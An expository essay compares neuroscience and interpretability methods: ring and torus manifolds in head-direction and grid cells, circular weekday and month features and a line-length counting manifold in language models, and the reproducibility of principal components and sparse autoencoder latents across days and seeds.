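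Researchers use persistent cohomology, which counts holes, to test for a ring without assuming one. The analyst treats the population activity at each moment as a point, places a ball around every point, and grows all the balls at the same rate. For example, if seven points are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, neighbouring balls touch and enclose a hole when their radius reaches 0.43. The hole disappears at a radius of 1, when all the balls meet in the middle. Holes in a random cloud of points usually close soon after they open, so a long-lived hole suggests a real loop. A torus should have two long-lived loops, one around the tube and one around the central hole, as well as a cavity inside the tube.

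Unlike a probe, this method doesn't need a named variable. Chaudhuri and colleagues found the ring in mice and read the animal's direction from it without fitting anything to the measured direction.

Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, needed far more neurons, because a surface takes more points to fill than a ring. They recorded 7,671 neurons in three rats and identified six modules, groups of grid cells with the same spacing. After reducing each module's activity to six principal components, they found the two loops and the cavity in all six modules while the rats foraged in an open box. These holes outlasted every hole in 1,000 shuffled datasets, made by shifting each cell's spikes in time by a random amount.

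That shuffle leaves the cells unrelated to one another, so it has the same weakness as the simple shuffles that Elsayed and Cunningham criticised. The rat's position affects every grid cell at once, and each cell's map repeats across the floor. *Modeled grid cells aligned by a flexible attractor* notes that researchers expect a torus from the symmetry of these maps. Di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025), in *The role of oscillations in grid cells’ toroidal topology*, simulated 75 unconnected cells with hexagonal maps and a shared oscillation, and the simulated activity also formed a torus. The torus found in an open box is therefore not evidence of an attractor.

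Di Sarra and colleagues also found that hexagonal maps were not enough to make the torus detectable. When they randomly shifted each recorded spike by a few hundred milliseconds, the torus disappeared, but the maps hardly changed. The recordings also looked much less like a torus when they analysed randomly chosen moments instead of only those when the population was most active.

### What sleep rules out

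Head directions form a circle, so the activity of any cells tuned to direction will trace a ring as the animal looks around, whether or not the cells are connected. *Evaluating State Space Discovery by Persistent Cohomology in the Spatial Representation System* makes the general point that such a shape may come from periodic inputs or from the network itself. Recordings during sleep can distinguish the two explanations. The head stays still and the animal sees nothing, so the ring should disappear if it came from sensory input.

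Fiete Lab's *Abstract concepts in the world map to matching shapes in the brain* (2019), a summary by the team behind the head-direction study, reports that the ring is the same in waking and sleep, and that activity is drawn back to it. *Local origin of excitatory–inhibitory tuning equivalence in a cortical network* describes the activity in rapid-eye-movement (REM) sleep as representing a virtual direction that drifts with no connection to the outside world.

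Gardner and colleagues found the torus in five of the six grid-cell modules during REM sleep and in four during slow-wave sleep. Individual cells also kept roughly the same positions on it. A cell's preferred position moved by about 32 degrees on average between waking and REM sleep, compared with 136 degrees when the researchers shuffled the cells. The module where they found no torus in either kind of sleep had only 72 suitable cells, and it scored poorly as a torus on di Sarra and colleagues' measure even when the rat was awake.

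Other evidence counts against the senses as the source of the torus. The floor of a box is not a torus, so the shape cannot have come directly from the space the grid cells map. *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* reports the same two-dimensional surface in mice that ran on a wheel with their heads fixed and could move only forwards or backwards.

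These results show that something inside the brain confines the activity to the ring or torus, but the source could be another brain area that drives the recorded cells. Gardner and colleagues argue that this is unlikely for grid cells. The place cells of the hippocampus, the most obvious source of input to grid cells, change their correlations under the same conditions, so grid cells that merely followed them should not keep a fixed torus. This is a reasonable argument that connections among the grid cells maintain the torus, although Gardner and colleagues allow that inputs may contribute. Di Sarra and colleagues favour a larger role for inputs, but they analysed only the open box and limit their conclusions to it.

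### How tuning curves bend a manifold

A single angle can occupy many dimensions if each neuron responds to a narrow range of directions, and the width of the tuning curves determines how many. Suppose neuron i fires at a rate g(θ − θᵢ), where θ is the direction of the head, θᵢ is the neuron's preferred direction, and g is a bell-shaped curve with a standard deviation of σ radians. If the preferred directions are evenly spread, the principal components come in pairs, cos kθ and sin kθ, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The variance of each is proportional to

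exp(−k²σ²)

Narrow tuning makes this fall off slowly, so more pairs matter:

| Standard deviation of tuning | Components for 90% of variance | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 57° | 2 | 2.2 |
| 29° | 4 | 4.3 |
| 14° | 9 | 9.2 |

The neurons represent a single variable in every row. Narrower tuning only makes the ring curve through more dimensions, and the hole-counting method would still find one loop.

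In *Characterizing Neural Manifolds' Properties and Curvatures using Normalizing Flows*, Bouss, Nestler and colleagues (2025) look for curvature in statistics that PCA ignores. If one signal depends on the square of another, three-way correlations can be nonzero, whereas they are zero for Gaussian data on a flat surface. They found such correlations in recordings from the visual cortex of macaques, and they found saddle-like surfaces when they used a neural network to learn the shape of the data.

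### Days and months on a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) brought curved features to wide attention in AI with *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They grouped SAE latents that point in similar directions, rebuilt the activations of GPT-2 and Mistral 7B from one group at a time, and plotted the principal components. The days of the week formed a circle in calendar order in one group, and the months did the same in another.

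A two-dimensional feature might just be two ordinary features side by side, so they needed a definition. They call a feature reducible if some rotation splits it in either of two ways:

- *Separable*: the two parts are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be.
- *A mixture*: the two parts are never active together, as with separate features for different breeds of dog.

A circle is neither a pair of independent variables nor a mixture of features that never occur together. Its horizontal and vertical coordinates are uncorrelated, but they are not independent, because a point at the far right must have a height of zero. Rotating the axes doesn't change this. Engels and colleagues scored 1,000 groups of GPT-2 latents on how far they were from fitting either description, and the groups for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th.

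They computed these scores on two-dimensional projections, which can change the result. Seven points can span six dimensions, and when they do, there is always a direction along which six days have the same value and the seventh differs. If the variation in the extra dimensions exceeds the noise, the full representation counts as a mixture, much as seven separate features for the seven days would.

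To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues asked questions such as which day is two days from Monday.

| Model | Weekday questions correct | Month questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

Guessing would give about 7 and 12, so GPT-2 has the circles but can't answer the questions. Having a circle is clearly not enough.

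For the other two models, they fitted a probe that maps the top five principal components onto a circle. They then moved the activation to a different day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this edit changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer. With five components and only seven days, a probe has a lot of freedom to fit a circle, but the plane they had found earlier from SAE latents worked nearly as well, and it kept working two layers away, where the fitted probe failed.

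So the models probably read the starting day from this plane, but this doesn't show that they then answer by moving around the circle. A model could read "Monday" from the circle, convert it to a number and add in the usual way. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites work by Feucht and colleagues in which a Llama model apparently does something like this, using base-10 addition for cyclic concepts.

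### A ring or seven separate points

Engels and colleagues thought the weekday circle might represent time continuously. Mistral's activation moved slightly towards Sunday when the input was "very early on Monday", and towards Tuesday when it was "very late on Monday". Gupta and colleagues tested this idea in Llama 3.1 8B, with further checks in two other models, and concluded that the circle is better described as seven separate states.

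They fitted a smooth closed curve through the average activation for each day and moved activations around it at constant speed. In layer 2, the output barely changed near each day's average and changed quickly between averages. Earlier researchers had seen smooth changes, but they had intervened close to the output, where changing the activations affects the predicted words almost directly.

Gupta and colleagues reproduced the shifts for time of day, but the shifts were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. The most telling test showed that the model represents the time of day mostly outside the ring. In sentences like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the activation halfway to the next or previous day changed the predicted time by about a minute. An equally large movement along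 a direction outside the ring made the predicted time 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later.

As a sentence became less definite about which of two days it meant, the activation moved towards the centre of the ring but stayed aligned with one of them, so uncertainty didn't fill the gaps between days either. In ordinary web text, the days formed seven clusters once Gupta and colleagues subtracted the average for each context. Before the subtraction the days seemed to overlap, but much of this spread came from the surrounding words, which shifted all seven days together.

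Counting holes could not have settled this alone, because seven isolated points produce a long-lived hole even if nothing ever lies between them. A mouse's head passes through every direction, so researchers can check that activity fills the ring, but writers have little reason to mention a day between Monday and Tuesday. Weekdays are therefore an easy case for the sceptic, and Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts such as colour to future work. They also acknowledge that the model's preferences among the weekday words explain much of the step-like pattern.

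### A curve that counts characters

The number of characters in a line of text takes many more values, and a model has an obvious use for it. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens, not characters, so it has to compute the lengths of the current and earlier lines and whether the next word will fit.

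Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's activations for each character count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages lay on a twisting curve. Six principal components accounted for 95% of the variance in these averages. A linear probe predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, but the researchers did not conclude from this that the model stores the count along a straight line. Ten sparse latents, each active over its own range of counts, traced the same curve, much as place cells cover a track. T-Tech's follow-up on open models, *chasing the counting manifold in open llms*, also reports latents with hill-shaped responses to position, and warns that automatically generated labels often omit the latents' role in counting.

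The twists themselves deserve little weight, because they can arise simply from neighbouring counts having similar averages. In a simple model by Gurnee and colleagues, points in 150 dimensions that each resemble only their neighbours form a rippled curve when projected into five dimensions.

Their evidence that the model uses the six-dimensional subspace is much better. Deleting the subspace seriously harmed the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the average activation for the true count with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line.

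They also found how the model uses the curve. Certain attention heads, the parts of the model that compare one token with another, rotate the curve for the current count so that it lines up with the curve for line width, at a small offset. Suppose that both curves were circles with 2 degrees per character and that a head rotated the count by 10 degrees. For a count of i and a width of k, the head would compute

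cos(2i + 10 − 2k)

This is largest when i is five less than k, whatever the width. A straight line could not produce this pattern, because multiplying the two numbers gives 2,250 for 45 characters on a line of 50 but 4,500 for 45 characters on a line of 100, where the end is much further away.

Extra dimensions sharpen the signal. With the single circle, a count 20 short of the width still scores 0.87 out of 1. Averaging over three circles that turn at one, two and three times its speed reduces that score to 0.46. The real model combines several heads with different offsets, because one head would not reliably distinguish, for example, 5 remaining characters from 17.

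Gurnee and colleagues then used this account to make the model miscount. They had noticed that some of the relevant heads also respond to "@@", a marker in records of changes to computer code. Inserting "@@" into ordinary prose, without changing the length of the line, diverted the heads' attention and disrupted the line break. Most of the 180 other character pairs they tested had only a moderate effect. A good fit to a curve would not have guaranteed this result, so it is strong evidence for the geometric account of what the heads do.

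The comparison with head direction is limited because the brain's ring stays active when its inputs stop, whereas the model works out its count from the tokens since the last line break. The model can use a curve as a variable without having anything like an attractor.

### A circle from the calendar alone

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why many of these shapes appear in the first place. They start with simple word-embedding models, which learn one vector per word from how often pairs of words occur near each other. If Pᵢⱼ is how often words i and j occur together and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are their separate frequencies, what matters is approximately

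Mᵢⱼ = log(Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ)

The embedding's components are the leading eigenvectors of M, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue. How often two months occur together in English text depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year.

Six alternate months are enough to see what follows. Let M be 5 for a month with itself, 3 for neighbours, 1 for months two places apart and 0 for opposites:

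| | Jan | Mar | May | Jul | Sep | Nov |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Mar | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| May | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Jul | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Sep | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Nov | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

Each row is the previous row moved one place to the right, which makes the matrix circulant. The eigenvectors of any such matrix are sines and cosines. Here, one of them is the cosine of 0, 60, 120, 180, 240 and 300 degrees:

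(1, ½, −½, −1, −½, ½)

Multiplying the January row by this list gives 5 + 1.5 − 0.5 + 0 − 0.5 + 1.5 = 7, which is 7 times the first entry. The March row gives 3.5, which is 7 times the second entry, and the other rows follow the same pattern, so the list is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 7. The matching list of sines has the same eigenvalue. The constant list has eigenvalue 13, but PCA removes it by subtracting the average. The other three eigenvalues are 1, so the first two principal components account for 14/17, or 82%, of the variance. Plotted on those two components, the months form a regular hexagon in calendar order.

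If every pair of different months had a value of 1 instead, all five remaining eigenvalues would be 4 and PCA would not favor a circle. The circle appears only if the statistics reflect the cyclic order of the months. The mathematics is the same as for tuned head-direction cells, where the overlap between the activity for two directions depends only on the angle between them.

Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes in embeddings trained on Wikipedia and inside large language models. The circle of months remained even after they removed all the information about months occurring together. Words such as "ski" and "beach" also follow the seasons, so how often a month appears with them can determine its vector's place in the year. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the order of the months, but number words were not.

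*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the argument to other symmetries and uses it to explain why language models place stars and other celestial objects on a sphere.

These proofs cover word embeddings, where each word has one fixed vector. Large models change a word's representation based on context, which the theory doesn't describe. For example, Karkada and colleagues report that when a prompt makes clear that "May" means the month, the circle becomes rounder from layer to layer.

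### Where a circle comes from and what it does

The month circle is not an artifact of PCA. Gupta and colleagues checked the analogous weekday circle without PCA, by finding the shortest round trip through the seven days' average activations in the full activation space. Of the 360 possible round trips, the shortest visited the days in calendar order.

They could also mean that we should expect the circle from simpler properties alone. As with concept hierarchies, this is largely true if co-occurrence counts as a simpler property. So finding a circle is poor evidence that a model understands the calendar or has learned a method for calculating dates.

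But we can't tell from a circle's origin whether the model uses it. The ring of head-direction cells matches the circular structure of directions, and nobody concludes from this that the brain ignores the ring. GPT-2 and Mistral both have weekday circles, presumably for the same statistical reasons, but changing the circle changed correct answers about dates only in Mistral.

A circle can also arise because a task needs one. Kitouni and colleagues describe small networks trained to add numbers that wrap around, as hours do on a clock. The networks arrange the numbers in a circle and add two of them by averaging their vectors. If the vectors have angles α and β, their average points along (α + β)/2 or in exactly the opposite direction, so pairs with the same sum fall on the same line through the centre. The network assigns an answer to each slice of the plane. In this case the researchers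 could see directly how the network uses the circle, by feeding in points from all over the plane and recording the output.

The statistical account weakens a popular kind of evidence, the success of linear probes. Karkada and colleagues prove that if the leading components vary slowly along a scale, a linear probe can recover a word's position on that scale from a few of those components, with less error as more are included. They use this to explain why probes can recover dates from the names of historical events, and latitude and longitude from the names of places. Such a probe would succeed even if nothing later in the model used the information.

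## Do the same components return when the analysis is repeated?

If a component is a real part of the brain or the model, it should reappear when someone repeats the analysis on new trials, on another day or from a different random starting point. Components often fail this test even with plentiful, clean data, usually because many different sets of components fit the data equally well. The method's assumptions, or chance, then determine which set the analyst sees.

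### Remixing two signals

PCA and similar methods describe a table of activity X as a product:

X = WZ

Z contains the value of each component at each moment, and W contains the weights that each neuron gives to the components. For any invertible matrix M,

WZ = (WM⁻¹)(MZ)

so an analyst can remix the components with M, undo the change in the weights and get exactly the same activity. For example, suppose that two signals switch on and off. Neuron A fires at twice signal 1 plus signal 2, and neuron B at signal 1 plus twice signal 2. Another analyst might use the sum and difference of the signals instead:

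| Moment | Signal 1 | Signal 2 | Neuron A | Neuron B | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

With semicolons between rows, the matrices are

W = [2 1; 1 2], M = [1 1; 1 −1], WM⁻¹ = [1.5 0.5; 1.5 −0.5]

So neuron A is also 1.5 times the sum plus 0.5 times the difference, and neuron B is 1.5 times the sum minus 0.5 times the difference. Both descriptions fit the recording exactly, and both would fit a longer one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes this problem, non-identifiability, from ordinary estimation error, which shrinks with more data. When several explanations fit equally well, minor choices such as the dataset or training settings can determine which one a researcher finds.

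### What orthogonality, independence and sparsity add

Extra assumptions can make the answer unique. PCA requires its components to be at right angles, so here it returns the sum, with 90% of the variance, and the difference, with 10%. It would return them every time, even though the directions of the two signals, (2, 1) and (1, 2), are only 37 degrees apart. PCA becomes unstable when two components have nearly equal variance, because any two perpendicular axes in their plane then meet its criterion about equally well.

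Independent component analysis looks for components that carry no information about one another. The two signals qualify, because all four combinations are equally common. The sum and difference are uncorrelated but not independent, since the difference can be 1 or −1 only when the sum is 1. The method would therefore recover the original signals, apart from their order, sign and scale. It cannot recover Gaussian signals, because they form a cloud that looks the same from every angle once the analyst has equalised their variances. It also fails if the signals depend on each other. If moment 4 never happened, the signals would have a correlation of −0.5, and a method that requires independent components could not return them.

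Sparsity favours descriptions with few active components. The original signals need four nonzero entries over the four moments, while the sum and difference need five, so sparsity also gives the right description here. But a larger dictionary could add a third direction, (3, 3), just for moment 4, reducing the original four entries to three. The usual SAE penalty at that moment would also fall, from 4.47 to 4.24. So a sparse method with more components than signals may create a separate unit for two signals that happen to occur together.

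### Matching components across days

Neuroscientists often repeat an analysis on trials they held back, as in cross-validated PCA. Repeating it weeks later is harder because the electrodes then pick up different neurons, which rules out comparing the weights neuron by neuron. In *Long-term stability of cortical population dynamics underlying consistent behavior*, Gallego, Perich and colleagues (2020) compared the components' time courses instead. They recorded for up to two years from motor, premotor and somatosensory cortex in six monkeys that reached for targets.

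For motor cortex, they kept ten principal components from each day and lined up the trials so that each column of the two tables came from the same moment of a reach in the same direction. They then used canonical correlation analysis (CCA). If L₁ and L₂ are the two tables, CCA finds weights **a** and **b** that maximise the correlation between

**a**ᵀL₁ and **b**ᵀL₂

CCA then finds a second pair of weighted sums, uncorrelated with the first pair, and so on. Because the weights can take any value, CCA can undo any invertible remixing. If one analyst used the signals in the example and another used their sum and difference, CCA would find two perfect correlations.

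In one set of motor cortex recordings, the correlation within the four best-matched pairs after alignment was on average 93% of the correlation between two halves of a single day's trials. Without alignment, it was 38%. So the individual principal components did not return reliably, but the set of time courses that can be built from them did.

After Gallego and colleagues aligned the activity, a decoder trained on one day's components also predicted hand velocity on later days almost as well as a new decoder would. Predicting a planned reach from premotor cortex was harder. In one example, a classifier identified the target 73% of the time on the day of training and 54% of the time on another day after alignment. With the raw recordings, its accuracy was 23%, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

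### Is agreement too easy to get?

CCA can find high correlations between unrelated data. With ten unrelated components on each side, the best correlation would be about 0.2 for 1,000 independent data points, 0.6 for 100, and exactly 1 for ten. A recording has far fewer independent points than samples, because activity is smooth and the monkey repeats the same few reaches. Gao and colleagues calculated that smooth activity in a similar task can spread over only about ten dimensions. If so, ten components from one day would overlap considerably with ten from another, almost regardless of what the circuit was doing.

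Gallego and colleagues ran several controls to address this. They distorted one day's components by multiplying them by a slow cosine, which kept them smooth, and the alignment became significantly worse. They also simulated neurons tuned to the hand's direction and speed, and the simulated activity aligned across days to some degree, but less well than the real activity. They then used tensor maximum entropy to make surrogate data that preserved the covariances between neurons and between reaches. These data also aligned less well, but they did not preserve the covariance over time, so they lacked the smoothness that makes alignment easy.

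The tuning simulation is the most relevant of these controls, though a richer tuning model might come closer to the data. Gallego and colleagues reply that any model of independently tuned neurons is incomplete because it leaves out the connections between them. That is true, but it doesn't show how much of the agreement requires those connections. Gallego and colleagues also acknowledge that CCA would hide any linear change in the brain's own dynamics between two days.

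In *Preserved neural dynamics across animals performing similar behaviour* (2023), Safaie, Chang and colleagues used the same method to compare different animals. In 126 comparisons between sessions from three monkeys, the correlations were nearly as high as those within a single session. Decoders trained on one monkey could predict another's hand movements. Agreement was weaker between mice, whose movements varied more. Safaie and colleagues suggest that members of a species share these dynamics because their brains develop under the same genetic constraints.

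The agreement between animals may only reflect that they were doing the same thing. According to *Progressively shifting patterns of co-modulation among premotor cortex neurons*, CCA showed, for example, that in both monkeys activity for a reach at 0 degrees was closer to activity for a reach at 45 degrees than to activity for one at 180 degrees. We should expect this of almost any brain area that distinguishes directions. One of Safaie and colleagues' controls compared random stretches of time with shuffled targets. This removes the shared behaviour, so it cannot test whether the agreement goes beyond what that behaviour would produce. A better control aligned only the average activity for each reach, and the time courses then matched much less well. But the animals also shared the timing of the movement, so shared behaviour could still explain the difference.

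Safaie and colleagues trained artificial recurrent networks to make the monkeys' reaches, and penalised some networks when their activity correlated with another network's. The penalised networks made the same movements with less similar activity, so the same behaviour does not require the same dynamics. However, the networks' activity was most similar without the penalty, even though they had no common ancestry, only the same design and task. Similar activity across animals may likewise show only that similar circuits tend to learn a task in similar ways.

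Other measures of similarity have related problems. *Dogs aren’t Cars* argues that one popular score for comparing artificial networks can reflect shared competence at a task more than a shared representation. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues changed how units were organised inside a network, but three standard similarity scores did not change significantly.

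Stable population activity is also weak evidence that the population matters more than its neurons, because the components will be stable if every neuron keeps its activity pattern. *Long-term stability of single neuron activity in the motor system* (Jensen, Harpaz and colleagues, 2022) tracked individual neurons continuously and found that they were stable too. But *Stable task information from an unstable neural population* (Rule, Loback and colleagues, 2020) found that activity in the parietal cortex of mice drifted over days. The drift was far more constrained than chance would predict, but it still gradually degraded a fixed readout.

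### Sparse autoencoders with different seeds

AI researchers can repeat an analysis under much better conditions than neuroscientists can, because they can train two SAEs on the same activations and change only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust across two seeds. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found much less agreement between individual latents.

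Paulo and Belrose paired each latent in one SAE with exactly one latent in another, choosing the pairs to maximise the average cosine similarity. They did this once for the encoders and once for the decoders, and counted a latent as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time. By this standard, two SAEs for Pythia-160M shared 42% of their 32,768 latents, and two for Llama 3 8B shared 30% of about 131,000. When they compared nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight.

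This is still far more agreement than chance would produce. Among 32,768 random directions in Pythia's 768 dimensions, the one nearest to a given latent would typically have a cosine of only about 0.15 with it. Agreement was higher for smaller dictionaries and for SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty instead of a fixed number of active latents, which may explain the earlier, more optimistic results.

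Many unmatched latents had accurate descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its cosine similarity with its partner in the other SAE was only 0.10. So an SAE can easily miss latents that a researcher would find interesting.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. They used the same cosine threshold of 0.7 but compared only decoder directions and allowed several latents to match the same one. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. When they trained on ten times as much text as in the main experiment, about 8% of latents were still unstable.

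The unstable latents were active less than half as often as the stable ones. Deleting them also did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions, although four times as many were deleted. But deleting a latent that matters only in unusual situations would barely change an average over ordinary text, as with the rare features in Korznikov and colleagues' tests.

### Changing the size of the dictionary

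The number of latents is another arbitrary choice. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether a larger SAE adds detail to a smaller one or finds different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, they used a method they call stitching, moving latents from one SAE into another and measuring the reconstruction error.

Leask and colleagues compared two GPT-2 SAEs, one with 768 latents and one with 1,536. In the larger SAE, 657 latents had no close counterpart in the smaller one, including a latent for the phrase "make sure". Adding such latents to the smaller SAE usually reduced its reconstruction error, so they carried information it had missed. Adding latents that did have close counterparts usually increased the error, because the SAE then represented the same information twice. The researchers could instead use these latents to replace the ones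 they resembled in the smaller SAE.

Some latents in the larger SAE had split off from a broader latent in the smaller one, but others resembled several of the smaller SAE's latents at once. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might use six latents, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger SAE can use nine, one for each combination, so that only one is active for a blue square. The sparsity penalty favours the second solution, just as it favoured the extra direction (3, 3) in the two-neuron example.

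To break up such combinations, they trained a second SAE on the 49,152 latent directions of a large SAE. The second SAE described each direction using about four of its own 2,304 latents. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words beginning with E, among others. A language model given only the descriptions of the parts picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time.

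These results are good evidence that larger SAEs do not simply converge on a list of basic units, but weaker evidence that the parts are more basic than the latents. The second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the latent directions, so the parts may leave out much of the Einstein latent. The second SAE also imposes its own sparsity, and one of a different size might produce different parts.

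### Does more training data help?

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They counted shared latents in the same way as Paulo and Belrose. For Gemma-2-2B, the results were:

| Training tokens | Shared latents, BatchTopK | Shared latents, ReLU |
|---|---|---|
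| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million tokens, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that an SAE has found the same latents. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that an SAE trained on part of the data and one trained on all of it will converge on the same latents as the data grow. But the proof assumes that the best solution is unique, which is itself in doubt.

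The figures may also overstate how well latents would reproduce if training started from different random weights. Two of the three matched pairs that the paper describes have the same index number in both SAEs. With thousands of latents, this would be very unlikely unless both SAEs began with the same random weights. A shared start could also explain why matching by encoder and matching by decoder gave the same partner for 67% of BatchTopK latents after 5 million tokens, when the average decoder cosine was only 0.45.

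The paper is also unclear about how long training lasted. It describes the number of optimisation steps as fixed but uses each activation only once, which is hard to reconcile with a constant batch size. If the smaller runs had fewer steps, the table mixes the effects of more data and longer training.

### Stability at the expense of fidelity

Researchers have proposed many ways to make SAEs more stable. Gerasimov and colleagues list several, including anchoring latents to typical data points, putting latents in a fixed order, and training on text that the model itself generated. Their own comparison of SAE types on GPT-2 shows how stability can trade off against accuracy:

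| SAE type | Average active latents | Variance explained | Latents in at least 95% of runs | Latents in at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

The ReLU SAE is by far the most stable, but it leaves about 50% more variance unexplained than the TopK SAE with a similar number of active latents. HierarchicalTopK, which trains one dictionary to work at several levels of sparsity, falls between the two. JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each latent. It matches the larger TopK SAE's accuracy with a third as many unstable latents, but has more latents active at a time.

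Gerasimov and colleagues avoided most of this trade-off by pooling latents from several runs. They removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 latents that recurred most often and briefly trained the resulting SAE. It explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE. However, it is stable partly because they selected latents for stability, and the method requires training several SAEs to produce one. The brief training at the end made some of the latents less reproducible, which suggests that unstable directions help with reconstruction.

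### Why stable latents can mislead and unstable ones can matter

Components produced by a method's bias return as reliably as real units do. PCA finds waves in both halves of any smooth recording, and a frozen random decoder would be identical in every run with the same seed. According to Paulo and Belrose, this matters in practice for Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs, because its developers started every SAE from the same seed. Changing the seed removes that source of agreement, but it doesn't remove SAEs' tendency to learn one feature for "blue square" instead of separate features for "blue" and "square".

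Stability also does not indicate correctness very well. TopK and BatchTopK had almost identical stability on GPT-2. Yet in the easier of Korznikov and colleagues' tests with artificial features, TopK recovered nearly all the true features and BatchTopK almost none.

Testing for stability does reveal one failure that descriptions miss. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although many latents still had accurate descriptions. The stable latents in the trained model therefore depend on something the model learned, even if the SAE influences how it is divided among them.

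An unstable latent may also come from something the model learned. Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data with 80 features spread over 32 dimensions and another 20 confined to a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 features in nearly every run, but the latents for the other 20 returned only about a quarter of the time. Different pairs of directions can describe the same points in a plane, so different SAEs can represent the same activity with different latents. The plane itself stays the same across runs, much as the sum and difference of two signals lie in the same plane as the signals themselves.

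In GPT-2, the directions of unstable latents also cluster in a region that is similar from run to run. The region has an effective dimensionality of about 450 to 500 out of 768, which is too large for us to learn much about a latent from knowing that it lies there. Better evidence of this similarity comes from a classifier that was trained to recognise unstable latents by their directions in one SAE and worked almost equally well on another. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that every unstable latent arises this way.

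Stitching could help explain why a latent appears in only one SAE. A researcher who finds a latent for deception in one SAE and no match in a second could add it to the second and measure the error on texts where the latent is active. If the error falls, the second SAE had missed information that the latent captures. If it doesn't, the second SAE probably already represents that information with other latents, and the first SAE learned this particular latent because of its random seed.

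## Could a component track something other than its label?

A component can appear in every analysis and still be mislabeled. It may track something real, such as an animal's fidgeting or the format of a prompt, that varied along with the variable the researcher had in mind. More data of the same kind won't reveal the mistake, because the two will still vary together.

### Movements that nobody had measured

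A neuron responds differently each time an animal sees the same picture, and researchers long treated this variation as noise. Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues (*Spontaneous behaviors drive multidimensional, brainwide activity*, 2019) filmed the faces of mice while recording about 10,000 neurons at a time in the visual cortex. The mice had almost nothing to look at, since they were in darkness or in front of a grey screen. Sixteen dimensions of facial movement predicted 31% of the reliable variance (the variance shared between separate groups of neurons), while running speed, pupil size and whisking together predicted only 17%. Facial movement also predicted activity in other areas, from the frontal cortex to the midbrain. The mice also moved in the same ways when they saw pictures, so Stringer and colleagues suggest that much of the supposed noise in visual responses is information about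 what the animal is doing.

Neural activity related to movement can also be mistaken for activity related to thought. In *Single-trial neural dynamics are dominated by richly varied movements*, Musall, Kaufman and colleagues (2019) trained 11 mice on a task. Each mouse grabbed handles, saw flashes or heard clicks on one side, waited a second and then licked a spout on that side. The researchers imaged activity across the top of the cortex and predicted it from three groups of variables. To find what each group contributed uniquely, they shuffled that group in time and measured how much worse the predictions became.

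| Variables | Variance explained alone | Unique contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Task, such as stimulus and choice | 17.6% | 2.9% |
| Instructed movements, such as licking | 17.3% | 3.6% |
| Uninstructed movements, such as whisking | 38.3% | 17.8% |

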